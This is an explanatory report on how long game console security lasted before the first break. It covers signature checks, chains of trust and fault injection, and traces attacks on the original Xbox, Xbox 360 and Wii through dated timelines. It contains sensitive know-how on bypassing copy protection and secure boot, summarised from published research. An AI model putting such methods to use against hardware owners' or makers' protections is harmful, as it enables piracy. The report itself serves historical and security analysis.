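# How long game console security lasted, from launch to first break

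## What counts as a break, and when the clock starts

Microsoft makes the Xbox, Sony makes the PlayStation, and Nintendo has made game consoles from the NES in the 1980s to the Switch 2 in 2025. Unlike a PC, a game console runs only software its maker has approved. The maker approves a program by attaching a digital signature, a string of numbers that nobody else can produce, and the console checks for that signature before running any program. A program without a valid signature is called unsigned code.

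Early consoles had no such lock. When engineers left Atari to found Activision and sell their own games for Atari's machine, Atari could only sue, as Prado recounts in *Breaking the console*. Nintendo changed that in 1985 with the NES, which had a security chip in the console and another in every licensed cartridge. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that every console before the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had ended up playing pirated games. How long each of them lasted is harder to establish, because people often mean different things by a break.

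### Why makers lock consoles

The usual explanation is financial. Makers sell the machine at or below cost and earn their income from games, including a standard 30% cut of other companies' games, according to Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021). If a game costs $60, the maker's cut is $18, so a maker that loses $100 on each console comes out ahead only after the owner buys six such games. If the owner copies games instead of buying them, the maker is left with the loss.

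Outsiders mostly have to guess how big the loss is, since none of the three companies publishes a breakdown. In 2021 a Microsoft executive testified in the court case between Epic Games and Apple that the company had never made money on an Xbox console, according to GeekWire's *Epic v. Apple trial reveals Microsoft never made money off Xbox hardware*. Apple asked the court to find the executive not credible because no documents had been produced to support the claim. A 2019 Microsoft analysis of its competitors, also disclosed in the trial and summarised by Axios, put Sony's hardware loss at 34% late in the life of the PlayStation 4 and Nintendo's Switch business at a 6% profit. Nintendo had meant the earlier Wii to sell at a profit too, according to *Console Hacking 2008*, a talk by marcan and bushing (2008), two of the people who broke its security.

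The subsidy may also be shrinking. Price rises in 2026 took the Xbox Series X to $800 and the PlayStation 5 Pro to $900 (Tom's Hardware, *Console market craters as Xbox sales crash 33%*), and Sony wants to avoid selling hardware at a significant loss (Lowry, 2026, *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses"*). Console makers still have a reason to lock their machines, and Nintendo does so as well. A maker that breaks even on the hardware still loses its cut of every game that somebody copies instead of buying.

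Unlike PC engineers, who protect the owner from strangers, console engineers have to defend against the owner, who has the machine at home for years and can open it up and solder wires to it. Microsoft's Xbox One designers assumed that the attacker could reach every pin on every chip, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's account of another talk by Chen. They trusted only the inside of the main processor, where the circuits are too small to alter at a sensible price, and treated any data from the drives, flash storage or memory as possibly forged.

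Microsoft accepted that a laboratory with the semiconductor industry's own equipment would get in, and aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. That target only works as a cost per console, because an attack that takes years to discover may cost only $20 to repeat. In that case the security has failed, however much the discovery cost.

Some attackers want free games, some want to cheat online, and others want to run the Linux operating system or homebrew (unlicensed software written by hobbyists). Each group needs different things from an attack, so a break that helps one can be useless to another.

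### From the power button to the game

The signature check uses a private key, which the maker keeps secret, and a matching public key, which every console contains. To approve a program P, the maker computes its hash H(P), a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of P does, and uses the private key to turn H(P) into a signature s. The console computes H(P) from the copy it has just read and uses the public key to check whether s is a valid signature for that hash. The public key cannot create signatures, so an owner who extracts it from the console cannot use it to approve programs.

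A secure start-up repeats that test at each stage:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the factory fixed into the chip, called the boot ROM. Nobody can change it afterwards, the maker included.
2. The boot ROM reads the next program, a bootloader, from flash storage, which the owner can rewrite. It tests the signature and stops if the test fails.
3. The bootloader loads and tests the stage after it, and so on until the operating system is running.
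4. The operating system tests the game.

Engineers call this a chain of trust. The Xbox 360 (2005) has two bootloaders between the boot ROM and the kernel (the core of the operating system), according to *Reset Glitch Hack*, a write-up from Free60, a hobbyist project that put Linux on the console. The first bootloader also turns on circuits that encrypt the memory and check it for tampering, because checking a program as it loads achieves little if the owner can alter it afterward.

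The kernel in turn contains a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and limits what it can do. Games on earlier consoles took over the whole machine. *Time for an Xb0t 360?*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, explained when the console was new to attackers that a game on the Xbox 360 has to send requests to the layer below instead. The hypervisor keeps all program code encrypted and read-only, so a bug in a game does not give an attacker control of the machine.

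All of this depends on the boot ROM. An attacker who gets past its check can load their own bootloader, which can skip every later check. Makers therefore keep the ROM small. The Xbox One's is about 64 kilobytes, including about 19 kilobytes of executable code, and Microsoft reviewed it heavily, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

### The kinds of break

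A copied-game break makes a console accept copied games without letting its owner run unsigned code. An exact copy of a game includes the maker's genuine signature, which proves who approved the program but not that anybody paid for it, so the console needs a separate test of whether the disc is an original. On the Xbox 360, the disc drive performed this test. Hackaday's *xbox 360 dvd firmware hack* (2006) describes how attackers replaced the drive's internal software with a version that always reports a genuine disc, which let people play copied games but not run Linux.

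A system-level break is the first public demonstration of unsigned code running with operating-system privileges or higher on a retail console. The definition specifies retail consoles because makers also build units with looser rules for game developers. Such a break lets an owner run any software, read secrets out of memory and switch off other checks, usually including those against copied games. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil (2010) reviewed a dozen locked devices and found that piracy had followed on every device whose lock was meant to prevent it, even when the attackers had only wanted homebrew.

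Running custom code inside a game does not count as a system-level break, though such a break often starts that way. Miceli (2025), in *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, started from a flaw in how a skateboarding game reads its saved files, but most of the work was getting past the hypervisor.

A boot-level break is an attack on the first code the chip runs. It gives the attacker everything a system-level break does, but before any of the console's other defences have started. The current example is the Xbox One, whose boot ROM was broken in March 2026, more than a decade after the console's release. Schneier (2026) noted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that the attack lets its user load unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor.

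A boot ROM is so small and closely reviewed that it may contain no mistake attackers can exploit. They can still make the chip run a correct program incorrectly, which is called fault injection or, often, glitching. *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks* (Giller, 2015), an introduction for security engineers, lists the methods: disturbing the chip's clock signal or power supply, heating the chip, or exposing it to radiation. Attackers usually target the points where a program checks a condition. For example, a bootloader compares two hashes and stops if they differ. A disturbance at the right instant can spoil the comparison or make the processor skip the instruction to stop, so the forged program runs.

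Most fault injection attempts fail, but a failed attempt generally requires only a restart, and a small circuit can keep trying until one works. Designers know this, so the Xbox One's boot ROM had to detect irregularities in power, memory and the order of its own instructions, according to the talk abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*. It also paused for random intervals so that an attacker could not time the disturbance. A patient enough attacker still got past these defenses. Fault injection cannot spread over the internet, because somebody has to open each console and fit the hardware.

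### Why some breaks last

A maker fixes a console's security flaw by releasing an update that replaces the software in its flash storage, including the hypervisor if the flaw is there. The maker then has to stop owners from reinstalling the old version, which still has a valid signature. An update can permanently burn fuses inside the processor so that the start-up code can detect outdated versions. Another method is a blocklist, such as the one in a bootloader on later Xbox 360s, which contains the hashes of two flawed kernels and stops if it finds either of them, according to Free60.

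An update protects a console only if the owner installs it. Makers encourage owners to update by requiring the newest software for online play, as Sony did on the PlayStation 3. Some consoles still run older, vulnerable software, but the number of them only decreases over time.

An update can fix a software flaw in consoles already sold, but it can't change a boot ROM. The maker can correct a boot ROM flaw only in a hardware revision, a later version of the same console with changed chips or boards. Consoles made before the revision, which may number in the tens of millions, stay vulnerable for as long as they work.

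### Starting and stopping the clock

Time to break is the number of months from a console's first retail sale anywhere to a stated kind of break. The count starts at first sale because that is the first day an outsider can buy the machine. First sale is also easy to date. Copetti's *Xbox 360* lists the console's launch dates as 22 November 2005 in America, 2 December in Europe and 10 December in Japan, so the choice of region changes its count by less than three weeks.

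Some people start the clock later than first sale. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) first lists the PlayStation 3 as lasting four years, then cuts this to 12 months, on the grounds that Sony had at first let owners install Linux and attackers only got to work after Sony removed that option. That may well be right about the motive. But counting from when people begin to care means assuming a theory of why they care, which is one of the things a table of dates ought to test, and counting from first sale avoids that assumption.

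The clock stops when someone publicly shows a break working on a retail console, whether in a video, a conference talk or a published description. The break still counts if the maker fixes the flaw a week later. The release of a tool that other people can use gets its own date, because it often comes months later and is what costs the maker money. For a console that nobody has publicly broken, we know only a minimum time to break.

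Private discoveries usually go unseen, because someone who finds a way in may keep it for their own use, sell it, or withhold it in case the maker fixes the hole. An anonymous commenter under Steil's post claimed that one of the first attacks on the original Xbox had circulated among pirates before it was publicly released as a way to load Linux. Nothing on the page supports this rumour, but a table of public dates could not rule it out. Each time to break is therefore an upper bound, because attackers may have succeeded before the public date.

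*Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) describes the first hole found in the Xbox 360's hypervisor and includes a timeline. The finders had unsigned code running privately on 16 November 2006 and demonstrated it publicly on 30 December, 44 days later. In between, they tried to reach Microsoft. Attackers who don't intend to tell the manufacturer have less reason to go public quickly.

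The main measure is the system-level break, in which unsigned code runs with the privileges of the operating system. This means much the same thing on every console, and the chain of signatures exists to prevent it. A copied-game break can depend mainly on the quality of one disc drive from an outside supplier, and boot-level breaks are so rare that many consoles would have no date.

### Six dates for one console

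The Xbox 360 shows how much the choice matters. All the months in this table run from 22 November 2005.

| Date | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Public video of a copied game running | 4 |
| May 2006 | Public release of the modified drive software | 6 |
| December 2006 | Public demonstration of unsigned code under the hypervisor's own privileges | 13 |
| February 2007 | Publication of the full details | 15 |
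| August 2011 | Release of a fault-injection attack that updates could not readily repair | 69 |
| February 2025 | Release of a software-only attack on the newest system software | about 231 |

The team that showed a copied racing game running on the Xbox 360 did not release its modified drive software, and the console still ran only signed, unmodified code, according to Engadget's *Xbox 360 DVD firmware hacked* (2006). Two months later somebody else released a version that anyone with the right model of drive could use. Microsoft replied that "the core security system has not been broken" (quoted in Williamson, *Microsoft respond to Xbox 360 firmware hack*, 2006). That was true, but it would not have reassured a company that sold games, because the console could now run copies.

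The system-level figure is thirteen months, but the flaw was not in the console at launch. Microsoft introduced it by accident in an update on 31 October 2006, and the attackers had private proof of it 16 days later. The figure therefore does not measure how long it took to find a hole in the original design, which perhaps had none that anyone could have found. The console might have stayed secure if Microsoft had written that update more carefully. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 9 January 2007, seven weeks before the full details came out. Owners who had not updated could still use it, but Domke and Steil (2009), who led the Free60 project, acknowledged two years later that updates had closed that route.

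The attack of August 2011 used fault injection to spoil a hash comparison during start-up. It succeeded on about one try in four and worked on the redesigned "slim" model, which an earlier hardware method could not open, according to Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011). It was not strictly a boot-level break, because it targeted a bootloader rather than the boot ROM. Free60 called the attack unpatchable because, on the slim, that bootloader never checks the fuses that would mark it as out of date. The slim had gone on sale in June 2010, so treating it as a separate console gives 14 months instead of 69.

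Miceli's 2025 attack needs no soldering and runs on any Xbox 360 model with the latest system software, according to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*. Miceli knew of only one earlier software flaw in the hypervisor, from 2006. So, except for the ten weeks when the latest system software had that flaw, the hypervisor of an up-to-date Xbox 360 withstood purely software attacks for more than 19 years.

Older tallies give different numbers for the Xbox 360. Steil put it at 12 months, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* said it fell "within a year". Both figures fit the private proof of November 2006, six days before the console's first anniversary, but neither source explains its count. Steil's table also omits the disc drive attack. Readers complained, and one reply argued that the attack was a separate matter and, if anything, deserved its own row.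 Under the rules above, this report gives the drive attack its own row, at 4 months, and lists the Xbox 360 as lasting 13 months before a system-level break.

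## 2001 to 2005: the original Xbox falls within months

Before the Xbox, console makers mainly protected the disc. Andrew Huang wrote in *Hacking the Xbox* (2003) that the original PlayStation's check was simple and used no cryptography, and that cheap hardware could override it. This hardware was the modchip, a small chip that owners soldered into a console to change how it ran. Vogel and Espinosa (2007), in a student history of Xbox hacking, describe modchips that let the PlayStation and PlayStation 2 run copied games and games from other regions. Sega's Dreamcast had its own disc format, but its drive could also read ordinary CDs. Huang's *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002) reports that after somebody found a back door in the Dreamcast's operating system, programs ran straight from a CD, so the special format protected nothing.

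Only rough upper limits are possible for these breaks. The Dreamcast went on sale in Japan in November 1998, and Huang treated its break as old news in May 2002, so it lasted at most 42 months. The PlayStation 2 followed in March 2000. In January 2002, Sony won a court case against the maker of Messiah, a PlayStation 2 modchip, according to Stanford University's *History* (2006). But by June, factories in the Far East were mass-producing the chip, according to The Register's *Xbox hackers take legal advice followed by an early bath* (2002). The PlayStation 2 therefore lasted at most 27 months before a copied-game break. Nintendo's GameCube, released in September 2001, was harder to begin attacking. Huang found no recognisable chip on its circuit board that might hold the start-up code, according to his online diary, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*.

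Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, wrote that the Xbox was broken before both of its rivals. The dates seem to contradict this for the PlayStation 2, since Sony was in court over Messiah before anyone is known to have broken the Xbox. The claim may be right if Steil counted from each console's launch, or did not count bypassing a disc check as breaking the security system.

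### A secret 512 bytes long

Microsoft wanted to keep copied games, homebrew and Linux off the Xbox, and used one security system against all three. The company had little time, so it built the console from PC parts, including an Intel processor and nVidia chips, and used a cut-down version of Windows 2000.

The Xbox used a standard Intel processor, and putting the boot ROM inside it would have meant paying for a custom version. Huang put the cost of the production masks alone at about a quarter of a million dollars. Microsoft instead hid the ROM in the southbridge, a chip that connects the processor to the drives and ports and that nVidia was already customising. Every time the console started, the hidden code travelled unencrypted from the southbridge to the processor over wires on the circuit board. Microsoft relied on the speed of those wires to protect the code, and a former employee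 confirmed to Steil that the developers thought nobody could read them.

The hidden boot ROM held only 512 bytes, too few for a public-key signature check, so Microsoft used RC4, a symmetric cipher in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The ROM decrypted the bootloader and then compared the bootloader's last four bytes with a fixed value. Every Xbox contained the same key, so anyone who learned it could encrypt their own bootloader and run it on any Xbox.

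The check was also weaker than its designers believed. RC4 expands the key into a stream of bytes k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and combines each with one byte of the program, so that cᵢ = pᵢ ⊕ kᵢ, where ⊕ flips each bit of pᵢ wherever kᵢ has a 1. Changing one encrypted byte therefore changes only the matching decrypted byte. Microsoft had assumed that a change would garble everything after it, in which case checking the end would have been enough. Huang's conference slides of August 2002, written after he had taken the system apart, describe RC4 in the same mistaken way.

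### Three weeks and fifty dollars

Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, started within a week or so of the launch. He removed the flash chip, copied its contents and posted them online. Within 12 hours, Microsoft phoned to ask him to take them down. The start-up code in the flash chip did not correctly decrypt the rest, and the console still started after hobbyists had erased that code, so the real start-up code had to be somewhere else. In his memo, Huang calls the false code a clever decoy, but Steil says it was an old draft that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident.

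Reading the ROM directly off the southbridge would have required an electron microscope and a specialist laboratory. The processor and memory connections each had too many wires to tap, but the link between the southbridge and its neighbouring chip had only ten signals. These were neatly laid out, and some had printed labels.

A commercial analyser for that link cost more than $25,000. Huang made a small adapter board instead, shaped its edge with a belt sander, and glued and soldered it to the Xbox. The adapter sent data to a reprogrammable chip on a board he had already built for his thesis on supercomputers. He could not tell from the captured data where the key began, so he wrote a program that tried every position until the decrypted output stopped looking random.

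According to the memo, the work took three weeks of spare time, including a five-day wait for the boards, and cost around $50 per board. Those figures exclude the thesis hardware, the MIT laboratory, a second Xbox that he stripped for parts, and the help of online hobbyists in working out that a hidden ROM existed. Still, he estimated in his slides that a fresh design with the reprogrammable chip on the same board would cost only $50 to $100. The work required rare skill, but others didn't need that skill once he had done it.

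### From launch to the saved-game attack

Months in this table are calendar months from November 2001.

| Date | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | The Xbox goes on sale | 0 |
| February 2002 | Huang reads the hidden code and extracts the key, without publishing | 3 |
| May 2002 | First modchip on sale | 6 |
| June 2002 | Huang's memo becomes public | 7 |
| August 2002 | Consoles with revised start-up code appear | 9 |
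| October 2002 | Hobbyists break the revised code | 11 |
| March 2003 | First public saved-game attack | 16 |
| July 2003 | The Xbox Linux Project releases its own saved-game attack | 20 |

Legal concerns caused most of the delay between February and June. MIT's legal department considered publication too risky under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing copy protection, and told Huang to publish as an individual. He got help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and MIT relented after Microsoft had reviewed the work. The memo is dated 26 May, and Reuters' *MIT Grad Student Hacks Into Xbox Security System* (2002) reported its release over the first weekend of June.

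By then a modchip was already on sale. A shop listing copied into a forum thread, *X-Box Mod Chip Now Available*, advertises the Xtender for $79, with a release date of 24 May, as able to start custom programs as well as copied games. The Xbox therefore lasted six months before a system-level break, and Huang's memo did not determine when that happened. The Xtender's makers must have found a way in themselves or learned of one privately. Huang wrote that many others had excellent results but kept them quiet for fear of the law. According to The Register (2002), most of the chips then in development carried altered firmware from Microsoft's development consoles.

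The date when copied games first ran is less clear. Hackaday's *How the Xbox Was Hacked* (2018) says that modified consoles could not at first deliver on the promise of playing copies, because a PC could not read Xbox discs. But South China Morning Post's *Mod-kits lay open world of options for Xbox*, written when modified consoles had been in Hong Kong shops for about a week, says that they played copied games. An anonymous tip in HITB's *XBOX hacked!!!* (2002) claims that copies were circulating in early April. May 2002 is the better date for the copied-game break too, because the Hong Kong report was written at the time and names places that sold the consoles, but April is possible.

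Early modchips needed about 30 soldered connections, and Tumbleson (2021) thought a novice had a high chance of ruining the console. Installation became easier after hobbyists noticed that an Xbox with no working flash chip looks for start-up software on an external connection. Microsoft needed this feature in the factory, where it soldered in blank flash chips and filled them afterward. Later modchips used the same connection with nine wires, and some had spring-loaded pins that needed no solder.

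### Why the revised start-up code failed

Microsoft responded by replacing the hidden ROM. It scrapped thousands of finished southbridge chips, and nVidia partly blamed the change for a write-off in its second-quarter results. Consoles with the new code appeared in Australia in August 2002.

The new design was more secure in theory. The code for checking signatures still did not fit in the hidden 512-byte ROM, so the ROM used a short hash to check a small loader in the flash chip, and that loader checked the signature on everything else. As long as the hash was sound, an attacker who stole the key could no longer use it to write a bootloader that the console would accept.

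Microsoft had built the hash from the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, presumably because of its small size. Cryptographers had shown in a 1996 paper that flipping certain pairs of bits in this cipher's key does not change its output. The hash used the program being checked as the key, so an attacker could change the loader without the hash detecting it. The hobbyists asked about the algorithm on an internet newsgroup, learned of the 1996 paper on a Friday in October, and by Saturday had found a change that redirected the loader to their own code.

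An older attack that did not depend on the hash still worked. It exploited a difference between AMD and Intel processors. When the original ROM rejected a bootloader, it deliberately ran past the end of memory to halt the machine. AMD processors halt there, but Intel processors continue from the start of memory, where an attacker could have placed an instruction. Microsoft had developed the Xbox on AMD chips, then switched to Intel and apparently never repeated the test.

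The fast bus again failed to protect the hidden ROM. Members of the Xbox Linux Project used a leftover compatibility feature of the Intel processor to make it start outside the ROM, then ran their own program to copy the ROM over a slow connection. Andy Green, a British engineer in the project, had the contents within a day. The team broke the new security in three days, according to Huang, and a separate modchip group did so at about the same time. Steil says the ROM was extracted two weeks after the new consoles "first appeared", which fits an October arrival in Britain but not the August sightings in Australia. Counted from August, the revised code lasted about two months, but the people who broke it probably couldn't buy a new console for most of that time.

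Because of the cost, Microsoft did not replace the southbridge again. In the last version of the Xbox, it moved the operating system into permanent memory and removed the convenient contact points for modchips. The southbridge could still start from an external chip, so modchips still worked but were harder to install.

### The attack through saved games

Both of those attacks required opening the console. On 29 March 2003, an anonymous hobbyist published one that did not, using a James Bond game and a USB storage device to start Linux on an unmodified Xbox. CNET News' *Hacker Cracks Xbox Challenge* reported that the attack apparently satisfied a $100,000 challenge funded by Michael Robertson, the founder of a Linux company.

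The Bond game did not check saved files carefully, so a doctored one could make it run somebody else's code. Several other games had similar flaws. Every Xbox game ran with the full privileges of the operating system, probably because that was slightly faster, so any of these flaws gave control of the whole machine.

Steil says that the Xbox Linux Project, which he led, had a saved-game attack working in January 2003 and tried to discuss it with Microsoft, but that Microsoft ignored them. The project's July release made the attack permanent. The Xbox's main menu program checked every file it loaded from the hard disk except two fonts, and a flaw in how it handled fonts let an altered font run code each time the console started.

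Microsoft fixed the flaw in the menu program, but hobbyists reinstalled the old version. When Microsoft blocked that version, they used a second program with the same flaw. Microsoft blocked that program too, but hobbyists found a third, which Microsoft could not block because its own online games depended on it.

### Which mistakes set the date

Steil sorts Microsoft's errors into eight of design, six of implementation and three of policy. The design errors include trading security for money and speed, relying on secrecy, underestimating attackers' resources, uniting different groups of attackers against the same protection, and rushing out fixes. The implementation errors are unread data sheets, ignorance of standard cryptography textbooks, inexperienced staff, incomplete checks, leftover code, and the failure to test on final hardware. The policy errors are letting the source code leak,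 having too few people review the security code, and refusing to talk to the people attacking it.

Fixing most of these mistakes would not have delayed the first break, because a console's security lasts only until the fastest attack succeeds. A fix helps only if it slows that attack, and then only until the next fastest one succeeds.

Microsoft disabled the Intel processor's debugging port by grounding a pin underneath the chip, and in 2002 Huang rejected an attack through that port as too expensive. RET2's *JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox 2023* (2023) made it work with five custom circuit boards that cost $40 including shipping and an obsolete debugger of a kind that once sold for at least $9,000. Steil argues that obstacles of this sort have no significant effect on attackers. This one did turn Huang away from the port, but he took an easier route.

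The first version of the Xbox failed because of its design, which sent the secret protecting every console across an exposed bus. Even if the cipher had behaved as Microsoft expected, anyone with the key could have encrypted a new bootloader correctly. Huang recommended a signature check in the boot ROM, which would have left no secret in the console worth stealing. The check needed a larger ROM than the original Xbox's 512 bytes, and the Xbox One's ROM would later hold nearly forty times that much code. Huang warned in his slides that even with the check, a precisely timed pulse on the bus could divert the processor to an attacker's code. Moving the ROM inside the processor as well would have made that attack extremely difficult. Together, the two changes would probably have kept the Xbox secure for more than six months, provided Microsoft also closed the holes in its start-up sequence.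 How much longer is guesswork, because games that ran with full privileges and had flaws in how they handled saved files were still on sale.

The revised Xbox fell mainly because of implementation errors. Steil thinks another revision of the southbridge chip, with a sound hash and the processor bug fixed, would have made modchips "virtually impossible". That is probably too strong, since nobody had yet tried Huang's pulse attack, but such a console would have withstood attackers for more than a few days. Separating games from the operating system, a design change, would have delayed the attack of March 2003 but would not have affected the modchips of 2002.

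Steil's policy argument is the hardest to test. He says no Linux hackers attacked the PlayStation because Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and that Microsoft could have avoided their attacks the same way. He led the Linux project and had an interest in that conclusion, but it has some support. Linux enthusiasts did much of the best work on the Xbox, and Princeton CITP's *Freeing the Xbox* (2006) noted their efforts to keep game copiers from using it. An official Linux might well have delayed the saved-game attack. It would hardly have stopped the Xtender, which was sold to people who wanted to play copied and imported games, and the PlayStation 2 had modchips even though Sony supported Linux on it.

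## 2005 to 2011: Xbox 360, Wii and PlayStation 3

Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony all avoided the original Xbox's worst mistake in their next consoles. Each put the boot ROM inside the processor, where nobody could read it off the circuit board's wires, and checked signatures with a public key. The Xbox 360 and the Wii still lasted only 13 months each before a system-level break, and the PlayStation 3 lasted 38 months.

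Much of what outsiders know about these three consoles comes from fail0verflow, a hacker group that broke the Wii's security and then turned to the PlayStation 3. Four of its members, including bushing, compared the consoles in December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. By then the makers had sold more than 70 million Wiis, 40 million Xbox 360s and 35 million PlayStation 3s. The months below are calendar months, counted from November 2005 for the Xbox 360 and from November 2006 for the other two.

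### Copied games on an Xbox 360 that still checked signatures

In 2006, attackers rewrote the software in the Xbox 360's disc drive but did not change the processor's signature check. Copied games ran because they still had Microsoft's real signature, but the processor would not have run a program with one changed byte.

Microsoft could still check for modified drives when a console went online. According to an announcement on the hardware site TechPowerUp, one replacement for the drive's software defeats all current and some future detection attempts by Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service. The claim is promotional, but it suggests that the contest over copied games had moved from the console to the network.

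The drive attack also made the processor easier to attack. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* explains how the attack that Free60 released in 2007 started from a King Kong game. Microsoft had signed the game's program but not its shaders, small programs that tell the graphics chip how to draw. An altered shader could make the graphics chip write into main memory without going through the processor. A disc with an altered shader was a copy, so the drive had to accept copies. According to a commenter under Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a modified drive was the most convenient way to do this, though swapping discs by hand also worked.

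Writing to memory was not enough by itself, because the hypervisor kept all program code encrypted and read-only. The attackers also needed the flaw that Anonymous Hacker described. Code outside the hypervisor asks it for a service by giving a number, which the hypervisor looks up in a table. The processor handles 64-bit numbers, so any request can be written as

n = 2³² × u + l,

where l is the lower half and u the upper half. The hypervisor checked only that l was below a limit, then used the whole of n to find the entry in the table. An attacker could therefore choose a harmless l and any u. On the Xbox 360, the upper part of an address also decides whether the memory protections apply, so the right u sent the hypervisor to an unprotected copy of the table, which the attacker could have filled in beforehand. Miceli thinks the mistake probably came from a compiler, the tool that translates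 source code into instructions, and not from the programmers.

The advisory gives no location for the "public demonstration" of 30 December 2006. In *Xbox 360 Security Hole Revealed, Already Patched*, Sasaki (2007) matched the advisory's timeline to a demonstration at that winter's Chaos Communication Congress.

### The flawed kernel returns in 2009

Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2007, and fuses in the processor were supposed to stop owners from reinstalling the old kernel. In August 2009, 45 months after launch, Free60 announced a way to bypass them.

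The attack depended on a feature left over from manufacturing, as the modchips for the original Xbox had. Microsoft needed to start newly assembled consoles before they had individual keys, so a bootloader skipped the check of the pairing data, which ties software to one console, if that data was blank. At first, this factory mode was no use to attackers because it ignored all updates and started the November 2005 kernel, which did not contain the flaw. Microsoft then changed a bootloader so that factory mode applied updates too. Attackers could now start the flawed October 2006 kernel no matter how many update fuses the console had burned.

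Newer consoles used a version of this bootloader that the attackers could not decrypt, but they had an older version and knew the hash that the new one had to match. They guessed what Microsoft had changed and edited the old version until its hash matched. They had reconstructed the exact program that Microsoft had written, so they did not need to break the hash function.

The 2009 attack also did not need the King Kong disc. A small chip that controls the fans and power button triggered the write to memory, with help from a debugging port on the graphics chip. Owners had to solder a few connections, but the console then started homebrew in less than five seconds.

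Microsoft issued an update that rewrote the bootloader, apparently to close the hole before Free60 could release its tools. Domke and Steil said that Microsoft had never before overwritten this part of the flash storage on consoles already sold. They warned that about one bootloader update in a thousand goes wrong on other systems, which would mean tens of thousands of ruined Xbox 360s. They were urging owners not to install the update, so they had a reason to stress the danger. Still, Microsoft's willingness to take the risk suggests that it took the attack seriously.

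In their talk a year later, bushing and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, nobody had bypassed the fuses to return an updated Xbox 360 to an older system. Free60's account contradicts this for consoles that had missed the summer 2009 update. However, the fuses that recorded the bootloader's own version were not bypassed, and Microsoft's fix relied on them.

### New models, new clocks

No single figure for how long the Xbox 360's security lasted describes every owner's experience well. The redesigned slim model went on sale in June 2010, after the 2009 route had been closed, and its buyers had no public way to run unsigned code until the fault-injection attack of August 2011, 14 months later. An owner who had kept an older console offline since 2008 had been running homebrew for most of that time.

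In the 2011 attack, a hacker called GliGli targeted the hardware because the software had so few weaknesses to exploit. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* quotes the view that the console was "designed to be secure from a software point of view". Its memory encryption, for example, used a different key at every start, derived partly from a hardware random number generator. The attack sent the processor a reset pulse during start-up that was too short to restart it properly but long enough to disrupt a hash check. Hackaday reported that consoles took a few minutes to start this way because most attempts failed. Free60's 2009 method was much faster, but it no longer worked on new machines.

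| Date | Attack | Months | Consoles it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Modified drive software | 6 | Those with a matching drive, for copied games only |
| December 2006 | Hypervisor flaw | 13 | Those with system software from a ten-week period |
| August 2009 | Hardware route to the same flaw | 45 | Those without the summer 2009 update |
| August 2011 | Reset glitch | 69 | Older models and the slim |
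| February 2025 | Bad Update, software only | 231 | All models, until switched off |
| October 2026 | Peer Pressure, software only | 251 | Older circuit boards, permanently |

### The software attacks of 2025 and 2026

Miceli first searched the hypervisor for flaws about 15 years before finding one that worked. The number of services the hypervisor offered to other programs had grown from 65 at launch to 120, and each could contain a flaw, but Miceli found nothing usable in them.

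The vulnerability was in one of the small Microsoft-signed programs that the hypervisor runs, mostly during system updates. The hypervisor typically does not check how old these programs are. Miceli downloaded about 85 update packages and extracted some 25 of the programs. One of them, used for updating bootloaders, kept its working data in memory that was encrypted but had no checksum, so other code on the console could overwrite the data without the hypervisor detecting it.

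An attacker who overwrites encrypted data normally gets garbage when the console decrypts it. But between restarts the console had only 1,024 ways to encrypt each block of memory, and one of its features would encrypt data the attacker chose. By trying repeatedly, Miceli could substitute meaningful data while the signed program was unpacking an update, and so overwrite part of the hypervisor.

The work took about two and a half months. The resulting attack succeeded around 35% of the time, could take 20 minutes, and had to be repeated each time the console was turned on. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025) reported that it worked even on Winchester, a late version of the circuit board that the site calls more secure. Miceli recommended that most people use the 2011 glitch instead, doubted that the new attack would ever be reliable enough to make permanent, and announced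 plans to stop hacking consoles.

Other people quickly improved it. One version, ABadAvatar, starts from the console's own menu, and Free60 tells users to expect a result within two minutes. ABadAvatar's September 2026 release raised the success rate again and started faster, according to *Bad Avatar 1.3 verbessert den XBOX 360 Hack* (2026).

In October 2026, more than 20 years after the first Xbox 360 went on sale, Miceli, who publishes software under the name Grimdoomer, released a permanent attack. Rob (2026) says in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that it alters the console's storage, without soldering, so that unsigned code runs at every start before the menu loads. The attack has to win a race against the start-up code, which it can do only with the delay of a mechanical hard drive. It does not work on the later Corona and Winchester boards because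 Microsoft had changed their southbridge chip.

### The Wii: drive chips, tweezers and a bad comparison

Nintendo protected the Wii's discs more thoroughly than its running programs. The console encrypted and signed everything on a game disc, so an attacker could not change any of it without detection. It also had a separate security processor and encrypted its internal storage with a key unique to each console. But it checked a program's signature only at installation. The main processor also ran everything with full privileges, as the original Xbox had, so a flaw in any game gave an attacker control of that processor.

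| Date | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | The Wii goes on sale | 0 |
| Soon after launch | Drive modchips run copied games | Not known |
| December 2007 | First public demonstration of unsigned code | 13 |
| By December 2008 | Hackers disclose the signature-check bug | At most 25 |
| By August 2009 | Nintendo corrects the start-up code in new consoles | At most 33 |

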